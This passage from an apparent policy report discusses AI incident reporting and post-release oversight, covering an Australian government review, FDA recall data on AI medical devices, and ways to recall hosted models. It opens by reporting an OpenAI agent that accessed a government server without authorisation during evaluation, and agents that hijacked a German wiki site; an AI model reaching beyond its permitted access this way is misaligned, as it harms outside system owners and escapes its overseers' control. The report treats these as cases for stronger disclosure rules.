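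The existing laws would probably not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, no critical service stopped, and the agent's target was a government server, not OpenAI's own monitoring. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, says that the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so a duty that began at release would not have covered it. A better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access to a system outside the company, whether or not it did harm. That would cover near misses, as aviation reporting does, without requiring a report on every odd result among billions of runs.

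The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines, including for "misaligned behaviour". According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the government accepted all 18 recommendations. In November it announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, with independent evaluation of models, security controls from development onwards and rapid notification of incidents. It plans to legislate in 2027.

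Voluntary disclosure failed in another case too. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. Large fines for incidents could make companies even less willing to look for them. Penalising concealment more heavily than the incident would reduce that problem, and resembles how aviation treats pilots who report their own mistakes.

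### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best evidence on how AI products fare after a premarket check comes from medical device recalls. A US recall can mean correcting a device rather than removing it, so many recalled programs stay in use after a software fix.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall records. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

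Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as medical specialty and year of clearance. Products from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large companies find more faults because they sell more units and have more staff looking.

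A link between recalls and missing validation is plausible but not settled. Among 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, those with no clinical study information were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of those with published studies, but the plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Only 43 of the 903 devices had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. Healthcare Brew reports that the US health department was "not able to confirm" the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study but did not point to an error.

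Recall counts also miss faults that nobody noticed, and Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. A clean recall record therefore doesn't prove that a program works. A hospital can ask the maker for a list of corrections since release, including those the maker called routine updates.

### Moving effort from review to monitoring

Some regulators and researchers want to rely less on evidence from before release and more on evidence from use. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets makers of certain digital devices for chronic conditions supply them before authorisation while collecting and reporting data on how the devices perform. It opened to applicants in January 2026. The FDA's new default of one main trial for a drug also makes evidence from after approval more important.

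The case for monitoring products after release is strongest for AI, because a test on stored images can't show how doctors will use a program, and a maker can often fix software in days. Monitoring also covers later versions and new groups of patients, which no test before release can do.

Monitoring can detect harm only after people have been harmed. If one harmed patient in ten leads to a report, and the maker acts after five reports, about 50 patients will have been harmed by then, however rare the harm is. If the program harms 20 patients a month and the fix takes two months, another 40 will be harmed in the meantime. Relying on monitoring may be acceptable for a program that causes unnecessary scans, but not for a model that could help someone release a virus.

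Regulators can also be slow to act on what they learn. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker ran a further trial. That trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

Lee and colleagues propose clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data, as an alternative to requiring clinical studies before clearance. This is better than ordinary monitoring because a maker that did nothing would lose its right to sell. It suits products like the sepsis alert, as long as the FDA sets the deadline and the required evidence at the start.

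### Recalling a model

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user within minutes, or return them all to an earlier version. No drug company can recall a drug that fast. The developer should test both procedures before launch, because a hospital program that depends on the model may fail when the model is withdrawn. It should also keep ready an older version that has passed its tests. If a fault is found, it should tell customers which of their past results may be affected.

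A developer can't recall published weights in this way. Even the search for the poisonous elixir in 1937 was easier, because the quantity was fixed, whereas anyone who keeps one copy of a model can make thousands more. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a developer can recall a hosted model only while its weights are secure.

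The authorities can still order hospitals and banks to stop using the model. Such orders work well against accidental harm, because a hospital that learns its sepsis program is faulty will want to replace it. The authorities can do more against deliberate misuse by helping software makers fix the flaws the model can exploit.
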